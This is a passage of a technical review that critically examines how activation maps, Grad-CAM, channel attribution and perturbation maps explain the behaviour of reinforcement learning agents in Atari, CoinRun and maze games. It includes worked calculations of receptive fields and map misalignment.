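| Game with the largest gain | Montezuma's Revenge, 100 to 1,200 points | Centipede, 184 to 8,391 | Frostbite, 1 to 37 |
| Average gain without that game | 42% | 101% | 177% |

(The text of the paper gives 12 games for BCO, but its table of scores shows 11. The averages and medians leave out games in which the plain agent scored zero and the gaze-trained agent didn't, since a percentage gain over zero has no meaning. There are two such games for BCO and four for T-REX.)

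For T-REX, the standard error of the average is 203 percentage points, more than half the gain. The gain on Frostbite is 3,567%, but 37 points is a very poor score in a game where plain behavioural cloning reaches 1,628 from 15 minutes of play.

The evidence from behavioural cloning is much better. With all 300 minutes of demonstrations, the gaze-trained agents scored higher in all 20 games, with gains from 9% to 327% and an average of 86%. AGIL, a rival method that feeds the gaze map to the network as an extra input, gained 52%. Part of that gain comes from AGIL's larger network, since the same network gained 28% when Saran and colleagues gave it a second copy of the frame instead of the gaze map.

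It's less clear that the gains depend on *human gaze*. For BCO, Saran and colleagues also trained agents with a map of what moved between the first and last frames of the input. With 300 minutes of data, the average gain was 213% with the motion map and 343% with gaze. Excluding Centipede, the averages are 108% for motion and 101% for gaze, so a signal that directs activity towards moving objects may do about as well as gaze.

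Some of the BCO agents may not have been using the screen. In Name This Game, the agents trained with gaze and those trained with motion scored exactly 2,770 points in each of 30 episodes. The simplest explanation is that both kinds repeated the same action whatever happened, though the scores alone can't prove it. Saran and colleagues say that for up to seven games BCO never learned to infer the human's actions accurately, and that gaze couldn't make up for this.

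There are two more reasons for caution. Saran and colleagues searched over seven to nine values of α, a setting the plain agents don't have, so the gaze-trained agents had more chances to do well. The reported spread for each game covers 30 episodes of a trained agent, so it doesn't show how much the result might change if they trained the agent again.

### A frame that gives away the last action

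An imitation agent can learn the wrong cause of the human's behaviour, a problem researchers call causal confusion. People often repeat an action for many frames, so an agent that can see the previous action may learn to copy it and pay little attention to the game. Saran and colleagues tested for this by writing the previous action onto the frames as text and training behavioural cloning agents on them, with and without the gaze loss.

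The plain agents' scores fell by 47.8% on average, and the gaze-trained agents' scores fell by 34.0%. Saran and colleagues conclude that gaze greatly reduces causal confusion. They also report that the gaze-trained agents scored 571% higher than the plain ones when both learned from the marked frames.

Each comparison depends heavily on one game. In H.E.R.O., the plain agent fell to 110 points while the gaze-trained agent kept 10,038. Without this game, the advantage drops from 571% to 100%. In Enduro, the gaze-trained agent's score rose from 4.2 to 8.3 when the text was added, a gain of 98%. Without Enduro, the average falls in score are 46.6% and 40.9%. The gaze-trained agent lost a smaller share of its score in 11 of the 20 games and a larger share in eight.

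Gaze helped a good deal in some games, especially H.E.R.O., but the gaze-trained agents still fell into the trap often enough to lose a third of their score. We would expect this if the gaze loss raises activity where the human looked but doesn't stop the later layers from using the text.

### Activity that the later layers may ignore

Higher scores are evidence that shaping the activation map changes what an agent does, but they don't show that the bright cells in a finished map are the ones the agent uses. Saran and colleagues accept this, so they also ran the blurring check.

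Their own example supports the objection more strongly than they state it. The activation maps they print, with and without the gaze loss, come from BCO agents playing Breakout. With the gaze loss, the layer is active where a human would look, yet the agent can barely play. It scored an average of 0.60 points per game after 15 minutes of demonstrations and 0.17 after 300 minutes, while a DQN agent scores about 385.

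The blurring check, which favoured the gaze loss in Breakout, was run on the T-REX network that predicts rewards. A separate network plays the game. It learns from the predicted rewards, and the gaze loss is not applied to it. The blur test therefore supports the claim that the predicted reward depends on the ball. The agent trained on that reward scored 387 points, compared with 46 for plain T-REX, but the test doesn't show what this agent responds to.

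An activation map doesn't have to be a correct explanation to be useful as a training signal, because the agent's score measures whether it helped. The map is still incomplete as an explanation because it leaves out everything after the last convolutional layer.

### Weighting each channel by the action

Grad-CAM, designed for image classifiers, takes the later layers into account. It is also a 1 × 1 filter, but it computes new weights for each frame and action.

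Let *h* be the logit of the chosen action and *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*) the activation of channel *k* at the cell in row *i* and column *j*. The gradient ∂*h*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the rate at which the logit rises as that one activation increases. A backward pass from the logit to the feature map gives this gradient for every channel and cell at once. Grad-CAM averages it over the *Z* cells of each channel:

*w*ₖ = (1/*Z*) Σ ∂*h*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

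Then it uses the averages as weights and adds up the channels:

map(*i*, *j*) = ReLU( Σ *w*ₖ *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*) )

ReLU replaces negative totals with zero, so only cells that count in favour of the action stay visible. *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata, 2019) adapts this form of the method to A3C agents with one change, replacing ReLU with ELU. ELU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns a negative number *x* into *eˣ* − 1, which lies between −1 and 0.

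In Pong, one channel might respond to the ball, with an activation of 1 and a weight of 0.8, and another to the score display, with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0. A third might respond to the opponent's paddle, with an activation of 2 and a weight of −0.5, so it counts against the action.

| | Plain sum of activations | Weighted sum | After ReLU | After ELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
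| Score display | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opponent's paddle | 2 | −1 | 0 | −0.63 |

The plain sum of the feature maps is highest at the score display, which has no effect on the action. Grad-CAM is zero at the display and highest at the ball. This large improvement requires only one backward pass, and it partly answers the objection that active features don't necessarily affect the action.

The change from ReLU to ELU is harder to defend. Weitkamp and colleagues made it because of the "dying ReLU" effect, in which a unit whose output is stuck at zero receives no gradient and stops learning. But Grad-CAM uses its final ReLU only to produce the heatmap, not to train the network.

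ELU also changes how the picture looks. Weitkamp and colleagues say that their maps run from 0 to 1. If their scaling sets the lowest cell to 0 and the highest to 1, the ball in the example becomes 1 and the opponent's paddle becomes 0. The score display and every empty cell have a weighted sum of 0, so they all become 0.44. The screen is then moderately bright, with a dark spot at the paddle, which counts against the action. A viewer might well conclude that the background matters.

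### What the average gradient leaves out

Grad-CAM weights each channel by its gradient averaged over the whole screen, so it can miss a channel if the same object matters differently in different places. Suppose a channel responds to the ball and has just two cells, and the gradient of the logit for "move left" is 1 at the left cell and −1 at the right. The average is 0, so the channel disappears from the map even though the action depends on it completely.

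The cancellation can't happen in a network that averages each channel over the screen before computing its outputs, because every cell of a channel then has the same gradient. But DQN's fully connected layer has separate weights for each position, which an agent needs if it has to move towards a ball.

Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, tried a variant called G1Grad-CAM, which should reduce this cancellation. It sets negative gradients to zero during backpropagation, before taking the average. If this removes the −1 in the example, the weight rises from 0 to 0.5 and the ball appears. However, a feature map that mainly counts against an action can then get a positive weight. For example, gradients of 0.2 and −1 average −0.4, but setting the −1 to zero raises the average to 0.1.

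Researchers also differ over which output to differentiate. Luo and colleagues use the probability of the action instead of its logit. The gradient of the probability *p* of action *a* is

∂*p*/∂*A* = *p* × (∂*h*/∂*A* − the average of ∂*h*/∂*A* over all actions, weighted by their probabilities)

A channel that raises every logit equally therefore has a weight of zero, whereas it would have a positive weight if the gradient were taken of the logit. The perturbation scores use probabilities for the same reason. However, the gradient of the probability shrinks as the agent becomes certain. With two actions, it is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.01 when *p* is 0.99. This makes no difference within a frame after rescaling, but it makes brightness hard to compare between frames.

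### Grad-CAM on agents that play games

Weitkamp and colleagues compared agents at different stages of training in Pong and BeamRider. To avoid favouring either agent, one of the researchers played an episode of each game, and the team showed both agents the same frames.

In Pong, the fully trained agent won every game 21 to 0, while the agent trained on 500,000 frames scored about 15. The less trained agent's map marked the ball in several frames where the agent moved up to meet it. The fully trained agent seemed to wait in a corner for a shot that always worked, without reacting to the ball most of the time. Greydanus and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about their own Pong agent by blurring parts of the input. The two findings support each other a little, but they concern different agents, and both draw on the agents' behaviour as well as the maps.

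In BeamRider, a space shooter, the agents fired all their torpedoes at the start of each level instead of saving them for the enemies that only a torpedo can destroy. When Weitkamp and colleagues showed the agent frames with the torpedoes still unused, the map was brightest at the torpedo icons. In 219 of 300 frames, the agent chose a move that fires a torpedo. But the icons were also bright when it chose another action, so the map was less specific to the action than a Grad-CAM map is meant to be. This could happen in a map based on logits if the icons raised several logits at once, but they didn't test that.

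Rosynski and colleagues looked for a link between the map and the agent's actions. They trained four kinds of agent on Breakout and the submarine game Seaquest, and expected Grad-CAM to emphasise a fish when the agent swam away from it or aimed at it. Grad-CAM didn't do this for any of the agents. They suggest that combining all the channels leaves too little difference between the objects that influence the current move and the others that the network recognises. The result is qualitative, based on watching videos, but it counts directly against the main reason for preferring Grad-CAM to a plain activation map.

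In Breakout, the Grad-CAM maps also didn't mark the place where the ball was about to break through the wall. In Seaquest, they missed the oxygen bar and the divers the agent had collected. Guided backpropagation, which carries only positive signals back to the pixels, did show these features.

This casts doubt on one of Weitkamp and colleagues' conclusions. Their Seaquest agent died because it never surfaced for oxygen, and their map didn't highlight the oxygen bar, so they suggest that the agent may never have connected the bar with the end of the episode. They may be right, but if Grad-CAM tends to miss the oxygen bar, the lack of highlighting there is poor evidence for it. Rosynski and colleagues describe an agent that hadn't learned to surface even though its value estimate responded to the bar.

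More strangely, the maps sometimes come out inverted, with everything bright except the objects. Weitkamp and colleagues show a Pong map that covers the whole field lightly but leaves out the ball. ELU combined with rescaling could produce this, but it can't be the only cause, because Rosynski and colleagues found inverted maps with the ordinary ReLU, especially in agents with little training. Luo and colleagues also found one, in a drone that had learned to fly only forward and to the right. The map marked the horizon instead of the cubes the drone was supposed to collect, a result they call "odd".

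An inverted map might be correct. A channel that responds to empty background and has a positive weight will brighten the background, and the network may be using that emptiness. But the inversion might also come from averaging gradients that point in different directions, and the map doesn't show which explanation is right.

Rosynski and colleagues got their best maps from the first convolutional layer, although Grad-CAM usually uses the last. Maps from higher layers were inverted more often and placed objects less accurately. They also found the maps useful early in training. After 325 Seaquest episodes, when the agent had chosen about three quarters of its actions at random, G1Grad-CAM already marked recognisable objects. The rewards didn't show that the agent was learning until about 1,500 episodes. But after 5,300 episodes, when the same agent was their best player, G1Grad-CAM showed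 nothing. So it may give an early sign that a network has begun to respond to objects, but you can't judge how well an agent plays by how clear its maps are.

Researchers have also used Grad-CAM to compare training methods. In *Pre-training with Non-expert Human Demonstration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, de la Cruz, Du and Taylor (2018) trained a network to predict the moves of unskilled human players, then used its weights to initialize A3C agents in six Atari games. Pre-training helped the agents learn faster, and the researchers used a modified Grad-CAM to study which features the agents had gained from the human data. An occasional misleading map does less harm when comparing training methods than when explaining a single move.

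### Finding out what a channel responds to

Grad-CAM still adds all the channels together, so it can't show whether a bright cell means "ball" or "enemy". Showing that requires keeping the channels separate. The fullest example of this approach uses an agent trained on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player jumps over enemies and circular saws to reach a coin. A program generates a new level each time, so the agent can't memorise them. The network sees one 64 by 64 colour image at a time and has five convolutional layers. After about 2 billion steps of training, the agent failed about one level in 200.

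The researchers who trained the agent focused on the third convolutional layer, which has 32 channels, because they found its features the easiest to recognise. They used integrated gradients to measure how much each activation contributes to the value estimate, which in this game is roughly the probability of reaching the coin. The method raises all the layer's activations from zero to their real values in ten equal steps and computes the gradient of the value estimate at each step. It then multiplies each activation by its average gradient.

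This keeps a separate number for every channel and every cell, so a channel can count for the action in one place and against it in another. The numbers add up to the difference between the value estimate for the real frame and the estimate with every activation at zero, apart from the error introduced by using only ten steps.

The researchers then compressed the channels into a few groups with non-negative matrix factorisation, a technique that describes a large table of non-negative numbers as a sum of a few simple patterns. Most groups were close to a single channel. To name a group, they searched a few thousand frames for the image patches where it was strongest. One group responded to saws, one to coins and one to enemies moving left. Another responded to anything moving right, whether an enemy or the agent.

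Grouping channels by contribution to the value estimate worked better than grouping them by activation, because it favours channels whose activity affects the estimate. But the groups' names are approximate, since the group for coins also responded to a small square in the upper left corner, where the game shows the agent's speed.

Showing the groups in separate colours made some of the agent's mistakes visible. In one frame, its estimated chance of success dropped from 94% to 85% because the saw group responded strongly to the agent's own figure, crouching against a mottled background.

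### Switching a feature off

If the saw group is really how the agent detects saws, removing it should make the agent run into them. The researchers removed it by editing the weights of the next layer. They described the group by a list *v* of 32 numbers, one for each channel, and changed the next layer's weights so that it ignores whatever part of its input lies along *v*. The matrix that does this is

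*P* = *I* − *vv*ᵀ / |*v*|²

where *I* is the matrix that changes nothing. If *v* contains a 1 for one channel and 0 for all the others, multiplying by *P* sets that channel to zero and leaves the rest alone. The actual groups were nearly this simple, so the edit amounts to disconnecting one channel.

They tested each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what had caused the failures.

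| | Saws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Without the saw group | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Without the group for enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Removing the group for saws made failures from saws about 34 times as common and hardly changed the other kinds of failure. Removing the group for enemies moving left was slightly less precise. It also increased failures from enemies moving right, possibly because enemies in CoinRun can turn round.

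This is much stronger evidence than any of the maps above. It doesn't depend on whether a picture looks plausible, and it measures what the agent does over thousands of levels instead of what one output does in one frame. It also avoids the problem of unnatural images, because the agent sees ordinary frames. (The edit may still put the later layers into a state they never met in training, but then one would expect the agent to get worse at everything, and it didn't.)

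The test also shows how much the reading missed. When the researchers made the saws invisible in the game itself, the original agent ran into them in 32.20% of levels. The edited agent's rate was 12.76%, only about two fifths as high, so it must have had other ways of detecting saws. Repeating the edit made the agent at most about 50% blind to saws before its other abilities suffered. So an agent can use a feature with a clear name and also use other features to detect the same object.

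It's doubtful whether the method would work as well on Atari. The researchers trained more CoinRun agents on smaller sets of levels and judged how many of each agent's features they could recognise. On average, they recognised about 84% of the features in agents trained on 100,000 levels and about 20% in agents trained on 100. These judgements were subjective, and the two researchers who made them often disagreed. The agents trained on 100 levels also completed only about 63% of new levels, compared with 99% for those trained on 100,000. Atari games usually repeat the same few layouts, so an agent can succeed with features that fit those screens but don't match anything a person would name.

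### A maze agent with no channel for its goal

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) looked for named features in an agent that moves a mouse through a maze towards a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese had always been in much the same part of the maze, and the agent had learned to head for the top right corner whether or not the cheese was there.

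The network has 15 convolutional layers. In the first, Trim and Grayston found channels that responded to walls, paths and corners, but none that responded only to the mouse or the cheese. In the next block of layers, several channels were active around the mouse, though slightly below its real position. They still found none for the cheese, which is arguably the most distinctive object in the image. They suggest that the network may ignore the cheese because it didn't need it in training, or that the resolution at this depth is too low to show it.

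Another possible explanation is that a deeper layer could represent the cheese as a combination of several channels, none of which is active only there, so looking through the channels one by one would miss it. This follows from their own comparison of channels to the blocks in block printing, where each block adds one colour and only the combined print shows the picture. The maze image, for example, has just four kinds of pixel, for wall, floor, mouse and cheese, which are easy to tell apart in full colour but not in the red, green or blue channel alone.

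Changing the activations, or the maze, gives a more direct answer. Trim and Grayston report that earlier researchers working on the maze task could control the mouse's behaviour by altering particular activations inside such a network. Trim and Grayston moved the cheese instead. With the cheese at the bottom left, the mouse still had a 69% probability of going right, towards its usual corner. When it was already in the top right corner, with a straight path to the cheese on its left, its probability of moving left was below 10%.

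## What a coarse map loses

Trim and Grayston suggested that their maze network might shrink the image too much for any channel to show the cheese. How much a network shrinks an image depends only on the sizes and strides of its filters, so we can calculate in advance the smallest object the last feature map can show separately and how far out of place it may appear. Perturbation maps have a similar limit, which depends on the size of the blur.

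### Receptive field and stride, layer by layer

In the first layer of the DQN, each cell depends on the 8 by 8 pixels under the filter, and neighbouring cells are 4 pixels apart. A filter in the second layer covers 4 by 4 first-layer cells. Along each side, the first cell covers 8 pixels and the other three add 4 each, so the receptive field is 8 + 3 × 4 = 20 pixels wide. This filter moves two cells at a time, so neighbouring second-layer cells are 2 × 4 = 8 pixels apart. A filter in the third layer covers 3 by 3 of these cells, so the receptive field grows to 20 + 2 × 8 = 36 pixels wide. This filter moves one cell at a time, so third-layer cells are also 8 pixels apart.

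The distance in input pixels between neighbouring cells is the cumulative stride. The same two rules apply to every layer:

field = field below + (filter size − 1) × cumulative stride below

cumulative stride = cumulative stride below × stride

| | Feature map | Receptive field | Cumulative stride |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, layer 1 | 20 × 20 | 8 | 4 |
| DQN, layer 2 | 9 × 9 | 20 | 8 |
| DQN, layer 3 | 7 × 7 | 36 | 8 |
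| A3C, layer 1 | 40 × 40 | 3 | 2 |
| A3C, layer 2 | 20 × 20 | 7 | 4 |
| A3C, layer 3 | 10 × 10 | 15 | 8 |
| A3C, layer 4 | 5 × 5 | 31 | 16 |

The A3C rows describe the network of Greydanus and colleagues. Its filters are smaller than DQN's, but it shrinks the frame in four steps, so its last map is even coarser.

A 36-by-36-pixel field covers 18% of the frame, and neighbouring fields overlap by 28 pixels. A pixel near the middle of the screen lies in the fields of four or five cells along each axis, so it can affect 16 to 25 of the 49 cells, while a pixel in the corner can affect only one.

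Some pixels in a field influence the cell more than others. A pixel near the middle of a DQN field reaches the cell by 16 routes through the filters of the lower layers, while a pixel in the corner has only one route. A cell therefore usually responds most to the middle of its field, although training can give large weights to the few routes from the edge.

### A ball and a paddle on the 7 by 7 grid

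The columns of the frame are numbered 0 to 83, and those of the last DQN map 0 to 6. The field of cell *m* covers pixels 8*m* to 8*m* + 35. Suppose a paddle two pixels wide stands at columns 74 and 75, as the agent's paddle does near the right edge in Pong. Only the fields of cells 5 and 6 contain it. A ball two pixels wide approaches from the left at the same height.

| Ball's columns | Cells that can respond to the ball | Cells that can also respond to the paddle |
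|---|---|---|
| 38–39 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | none |
| 40–41 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 |
| 50–51 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 5, 6 |
| 66–67 | 4, 5, 6 | 5, 6 |
| 70–71 | 5, 6 | 5, 6 |

Once the ball reaches column 40, at least one cell can respond to both the ball and the paddle, even though 32 empty columns still separate them. From column 68 onwards, every cell that can respond to the ball can also respond to the paddle.

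Two objects can share a field and still appear as separate spots if each is brightest in a different cell. In the best case, each object would affect only the cell whose field is centred closest to it. The fields of cells 5 and 6 are centred at columns 57.5 and 65.5, so cell 6 would respond to everything from column 62 to the edge of the screen. A ball in that strip brightens the same cell as the paddle, and a ball between columns 54 and 61 brightens the cell next to it, which makes one wide spot. A darker cell can separate the ball from the paddle only while the ball is left of column 54. Even in this best case, the ball merges with the paddle for the last 20 columns of its approach, when the agent most needs to know where it is.

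The ball may also be too faint to notice. If it is two pixels high as well, it fills 4 of the 1,296 pixels in a field. If one of 64 channels responds to it, an activation of 3 adds 3/64, or about 0.05, to the cell's average over channels. A wall of bricks that activates twenty channels would be far brighter.

Medical researchers have the same problem, and they can check their maps against marked examples. In *Weakly Supervised Object Detection with 2D and 3D Regression Neural Networks*, Dubost, Adams and colleagues (2019) looked for enlarged perivascular spaces, brain lesions so small that they are at the limit of the scan's resolution, in 2,202 three-dimensional scans. They trained networks only to count the lesions, then located them with heat maps and compared the locations with lesion centres that people had marked. They argue that the usual maps from the last layer are too coarse for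 small objects, and their own network restores its feature maps to the full size of the scan before producing the count.

On test images made of handwritten digits, this network located the digits better than every method it was compared with, including Grad-CAM. On the brain scans, it had the fewest false detections in all four brain regions, but the best area under the curve in only two. The network with the finer map therefore had a less consistent advantage on real lesions than on digits. The networks also differed in more than the size of their last map, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of resolution.

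### Stretching puts the map in the wrong place

Software usually stretches a 7 by 7 map to 84 by 84 pixels to lay it over the frame, so each cell covers a 12-pixel square. The first square is centred at pixel 5.5, but the first cell's field runs from pixel 0 to 35 and is centred at 17.5. The stretched map therefore shows that cell's activity 12 pixels too far to the left.

For cell *m*, the centre of the field is at 8*m* + 17.5 and the centre of the square is at 12*m* + 5.5. The error is the difference:

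error = 12 − 4*m*

The centre of a cell's field minus the position where the map shows it is 12 pixels at the left edge, 0 in the middle column and −12 at the right edge, and the rows follow the same pattern. Away from the middle, the map therefore shows objects too far out. A ball at column 65.5, the centre of cell 6's field, appears at 77.5, beyond the paddle.

(Some software instead puts the centres of the outermost cells exactly on the outermost pixels. The error at the edge is then 17.5 pixels.)

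*Pay Attention to What and Where?* (Pham and Cangelosi, 2025) gives a general formula for this displacement in a single convolution, in terms of the filter's size, its stride and the width of the image. The formula gives the same 12 − 4*m* at the centre of the field if we use the receptive field of 36 and cumulative stride of 8 for the whole DQN stack.

The A3C network has a different error, caused by its border of zeros. Its filters start on the border at the left and top, but with a stride of 2 they never reach the border at the right and bottom. The receptive fields of its last layer are centred at pixels 0, 16, 32, 48 and 64, while the squares of the stretched map are centred at 7.5, 23.5 and so on. Everything therefore appears 7.5 pixels too far right and 7.5 pixels too low, wherever it is on the screen.

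*Compression and Localization in Reinforcement Learning for ATARI Games* (2019) stretches the 7 by 7 maps of small Atari agents to the size of the original game frame. If these agents use DQN's filters, the error at the edges is a seventh of the frame, or about 23 pixels across and 30 down on a screen of 160 by 210, which is enough to move a highlight from one object to another.

The map can be realigned without extra computation by placing each cell's value at the centre of its receptive field and interpolating between those points. This corrects the position of the map as a whole, but the cells are still 8 pixels apart, and each can still respond to an object anywhere in its field.

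Pham and Cangelosi also found displacements that stretching alone can't explain in S3TA, an earlier Atari agent with four attention heads that each produce a separate map. In Space Invaders, one head's highlight lay above and to the left of the enemies, and another's lay below and to the left. The stretching error depends only on the position in the grid, so it should be the same for both heads. Pham and Cangelosi point to the overlapping windows, because several cells can respond to the same object and any of them may be highlighted. In the DQN network, a ball at column 35 is still inside the field of cell 0. If that cell responds most strongly, the stretched map shows the ball at column 5.5, nearly 30 pixels from where it is.

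### The agent can use detail that the map hides

An agent can represent an object's position more precisely than a coarse activation map shows. Each cell of DQN's last map holds 64 numbers, one per channel, and together they can encode where an object is within the cell's receptive field.

Suppose one channel has an activation of 2 when the ball is in the left half of the field and 0 when it is in the right half, and a second channel does the reverse. Their average is 1 in both cases, so the activation map doesn't change as the ball crosses the field. But a unit in the next layer with weights of 1 and −1 receives 2 when the ball is on the left and −2 when it is on the right, and the agent could use this difference to choose which way to move its paddle. Such channels are easy to build, since a filter can have positive weights in its left half and zeros in its right.

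In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) tested an extreme version of this idea. They placed a small photograph on one square of an otherwise black grid and trained a network to identify which square held it. The network averaged each channel over the entire image just before its output layer, so that layer received no spatial grid. It still identified the right square with 100% accuracy, even on a 7 by 7 grid.

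They then trained a similar network that shuffled the averaged channels before its final layer. On the 7 by 7 grid, its accuracy was between 21% and 24%, depending on how the network filled the border of the image, compared with about 2% for guessing. Shuffling reduced accuracy much less when the task was to name the object in the photograph. With a border of zeros, that accuracy was 82.1% without shuffling and 69.9% with it.

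Averaging a cell's channels to make an activation map loses everything that shuffling them destroys, because the average is the same in any order. It also loses more than shuffling does, because it reduces the full list of values to a single number. The Euclidean norm ignores the order too. A 1 × 1 filter with unequal weights keeps some information about the order, but still reduces 64 numbers to one.

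Islam and colleagues trained these networks to report positions, which an ordinary classifier has less need to do. But they also studied networks that label every pixel of a street scene, and looked for channels tied to one region of the image. Interfering with those channels could impair the labels especially in that region, so these networks did use the position information in their channels.

*Compression and Localization in Reinforcement Learning for ATARI Games* trains small student networks to imitate a larger DQN agent. Their last convolutional layer has 32 channels of 7 by 7 cells, and the network passes on only the highest value in each channel. Any information the students use about the ball's position must therefore be encoded in which channels are active and how strongly. Barring ties, only 32 of the layer's 1,568 activations can affect the action on a given frame, but the heat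 map can show all of them.

Another way to find out what a layer contains is to train a probe, a small model that tries to predict something, such as the ball's position, from the layer's activations. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) applies probes to world models, networks that learn to predict a game's next frames. One of them, DIAMOND, passes each frame through a narrow middle layer called the bottleneck. The paper measures probe accuracy with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for doing no better than always guessing the average. A linear probe for the ball's horizontal position reached 0.81 at the bottleneck, but *R*² was negative in the early layers, as low as −1.45. In Pong, *R*² was higher, at 0.98.

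Compression therefore needn't remove the position of a small object, and may even make it easier for a simple readout to find. The early layers must have contained the ball's position in some form, because the later layers had no other source for it. However, DIAMOND is not an agent, and a successful probe shows only that the information is available, not that the network uses it. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019), linear probes could recover a good deal about the state of the game even from an untrained convolutional network with random weights.

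### Choosing an earlier layer

Taking the activation map from an earlier layer makes it finer. DQN's first layer has 400 cells, each with a field 8 pixels wide, so a ball and a paddle 20 pixels apart never share a cell. Stretching this map over the input misplaces cells by less than 2 pixels at the edges.

A first-layer cell's 8-pixel field can hold the ball or part of the paddle, but seldom both. The cell therefore can't represent that the ball is heading above the paddle, which is the kind of fact a move depends on. Its filter responds to a small bright shape anywhere on the screen, and the second and third layers may combine that response with others or give it little weight. The first layer's map is therefore closer to a filtered copy of the screen. The last layer's activations are computed from those combinations, so they are likely to have more to do with the decision, although the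 fully connected layer can still give them little weight.

Saran and Short used maps of two sizes, which may illustrate this trade-off. For behavioural cloning, they compared human gaze with a 21 by 21 activation map. For the other two imitation methods, they stretched a 7 by 7 map to 84 by 84 before comparing it with gaze. On an 84 by 84 pixel frame, each cell of the 21 by 21 map covers 4 by 4 pixels, while each cell of the original 7 by 7 map covers 12 by 12.

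Both maps come from the last convolutional layer of their networks. The behavioural cloning map is finer because its network shrinks the image less than the network for cloning from observation. Both networks have three convolutional layers followed by one fully connected layer, so the finer map is as close to the decision as the coarse one. A map from a late layer therefore does not have to be coarse. Behavioural cloning also had the most consistent gains from the gaze loss, but the methods differ in so many other ways that this is only weak evidence about the effect of map size.

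The coarse map makes the loss harder to satisfy. The gaze maps spread each fixation over a Gaussian with a standard deviation of one degree of the player's field of view, and the screen was 44.6 degrees wide and 28.5 high. On an 84 by 84 frame, that standard deviation is roughly 2 pixels horizontally and 3 vertically. A map of 12-pixel squares can't match such a narrow spot, however well the network has learned where the human looks. The misplacement from stretching probably matters less here than in a picture, since the network can learn to respond to whatever the loss puts at a cell's stretched position, as long as it is within the cell's receptive field.

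Evidence about which layer gives the best maps is mixed. Rosynski and colleagues got their best Grad-CAM maps of Atari agents from the first layer. But when Dubost and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to brain scans, maps from the first layers highlighted large structures and did not help find lesions. The difference may depend on how much context is needed to recognise the object. A sprite stands out against a black background, while a lesion can easily be mistaken for other lesions or healthy tissue. Rosynski and colleagues also judged the maps by eye, and a fine map that outlines every sprite looks good whether or not the agent uses the sprites.

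Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) used insertion and deletion scores to compare maps from the input layer of image classifiers with maps from hidden layers, which lie between the input and the output. Insertion starts from a blurred photograph and restores its pixels in the order given by the map, so a good map makes the probability of the right class rise quickly. Deletion removes pixels in the same order, so a good map makes it fall quickly. Across four networks and both scores, the hidden-layer maps did better in six of eight comparisons.

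In one of these networks, ResNet-34, the best insertion score for a hidden-layer map was 0.679, compared with 0.648 for Grad-CAM at the last layer. The best deletion score for a hidden-layer map was 0.045, compared with 0.127 for Grad-CAM (lower is better). The hidden-layer maps also came from a different method, so the layer may not account for all of the improvement. The best layer for insertion was deeper than the best layer for deletion, so there isn't one right layer even within a single network, though a middle layer may be a good compromise.

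### A grid pattern that comes from the stride

Maps based on gradients can also show patterns unrelated to the image's content when the network shrinks the image. If a filter moves two pixels at a time, each pixel is multiplied by only some of its weights. Herdt and colleagues show this with a 2 by 2 filter that has three weights of 1 and one of −1, moved in steps of 2 across a 16 by 16 image. Each pixel is multiplied by exactly one weight, so the gradient of the total output is −1 at one pixel in each 2 by 2 block and 1 at the other three.

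The Atari networks have the same property. In DQN's first layer, a pixel away from the edges lines up with only four of the 64 positions in each 8 by 8 filter, and which four depends on where the pixel falls in a repeating 4 by 4 pattern. In the A3C network, the filters are three pixels wide and move two pixels at a time, so each filter covers some pixels once, some twice and some four times. This may be partly why Greydanus and colleagues found gradient maps of their agents so hard to read, although they suggested a different reason.

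To remove the pattern, Herdt and colleagues replaced most of the shrinking steps with trained substitutes that treat neighbouring pixels evenly. The maps became smoother, and accuracy hardly dropped (from 73.29% to 73.12% in ResNet-34).

But across the networks trained on everyday photographs, the deletion score was 11.8% worse on average with the substitutes. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the original networks may depend on fewer pixels, because some pixels matter more than their neighbours. If so, part of the pattern reflects how the network uses its input, and smoothing it away makes the map easier to read but slightly less accurate about the original network.

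### The blur has a size too

A perturbation map avoids the network's grid, but the blur itself is several pixels wide. Greydanus and colleagues use a mask with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. If the logits change in proportion to how much of a one-pixel ball's brightness the blur removes, the score is proportional to the square of that amount, because it is a squared change. A blur centred 5 pixels from the ball would then still get 37% of the full score, and one centred 10 pixels away would get 2%. The ball would appear as a spot about 8 pixels wide at half its peak score.

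On the same assumption, two small, equally important objects that affect different logits merge into one peak unless they are more than about 7 pixels apart. If both change the same logit in the same direction, they have to be more than 10 pixels apart. Both distances are still much shorter than those needed in the last feature map of the same network, where the cells are 16 pixels apart and two objects may have to be 32 pixels apart to leave a darker cell between them.

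Testing only every fifth pixel adds smaller errors. The ball can be up to two pixels from the nearest tested point in each direction, which can reduce its highest score to about 73% of the full value. As the ball moves, its score may therefore vary by more than a quarter while its importance to the agent stays the same. The map is also 2 pixels out of place unless the software corrects for it, because the tested points are at pixels 0, 5 and 10, but stretching the map puts the centres of their squares at 2, 7 and 12.

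Testing every pixel would remove the flicker, but it wouldn't separate objects that the blur covers together. That takes a narrower mask, but a mask narrow enough to isolate the ball would blur only a small part of the paddle at a time. If the network can find the paddle from the part left unblurred, each blur scores low and the paddle fades from the map. The mask has to be roughly the size of the object, and a game usually has objects of several sizes.

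Dubost and colleagues left perturbation methods out of their comparison for a related reason. They found these methods harder to tune than the others, "especially for the detection of small objects".

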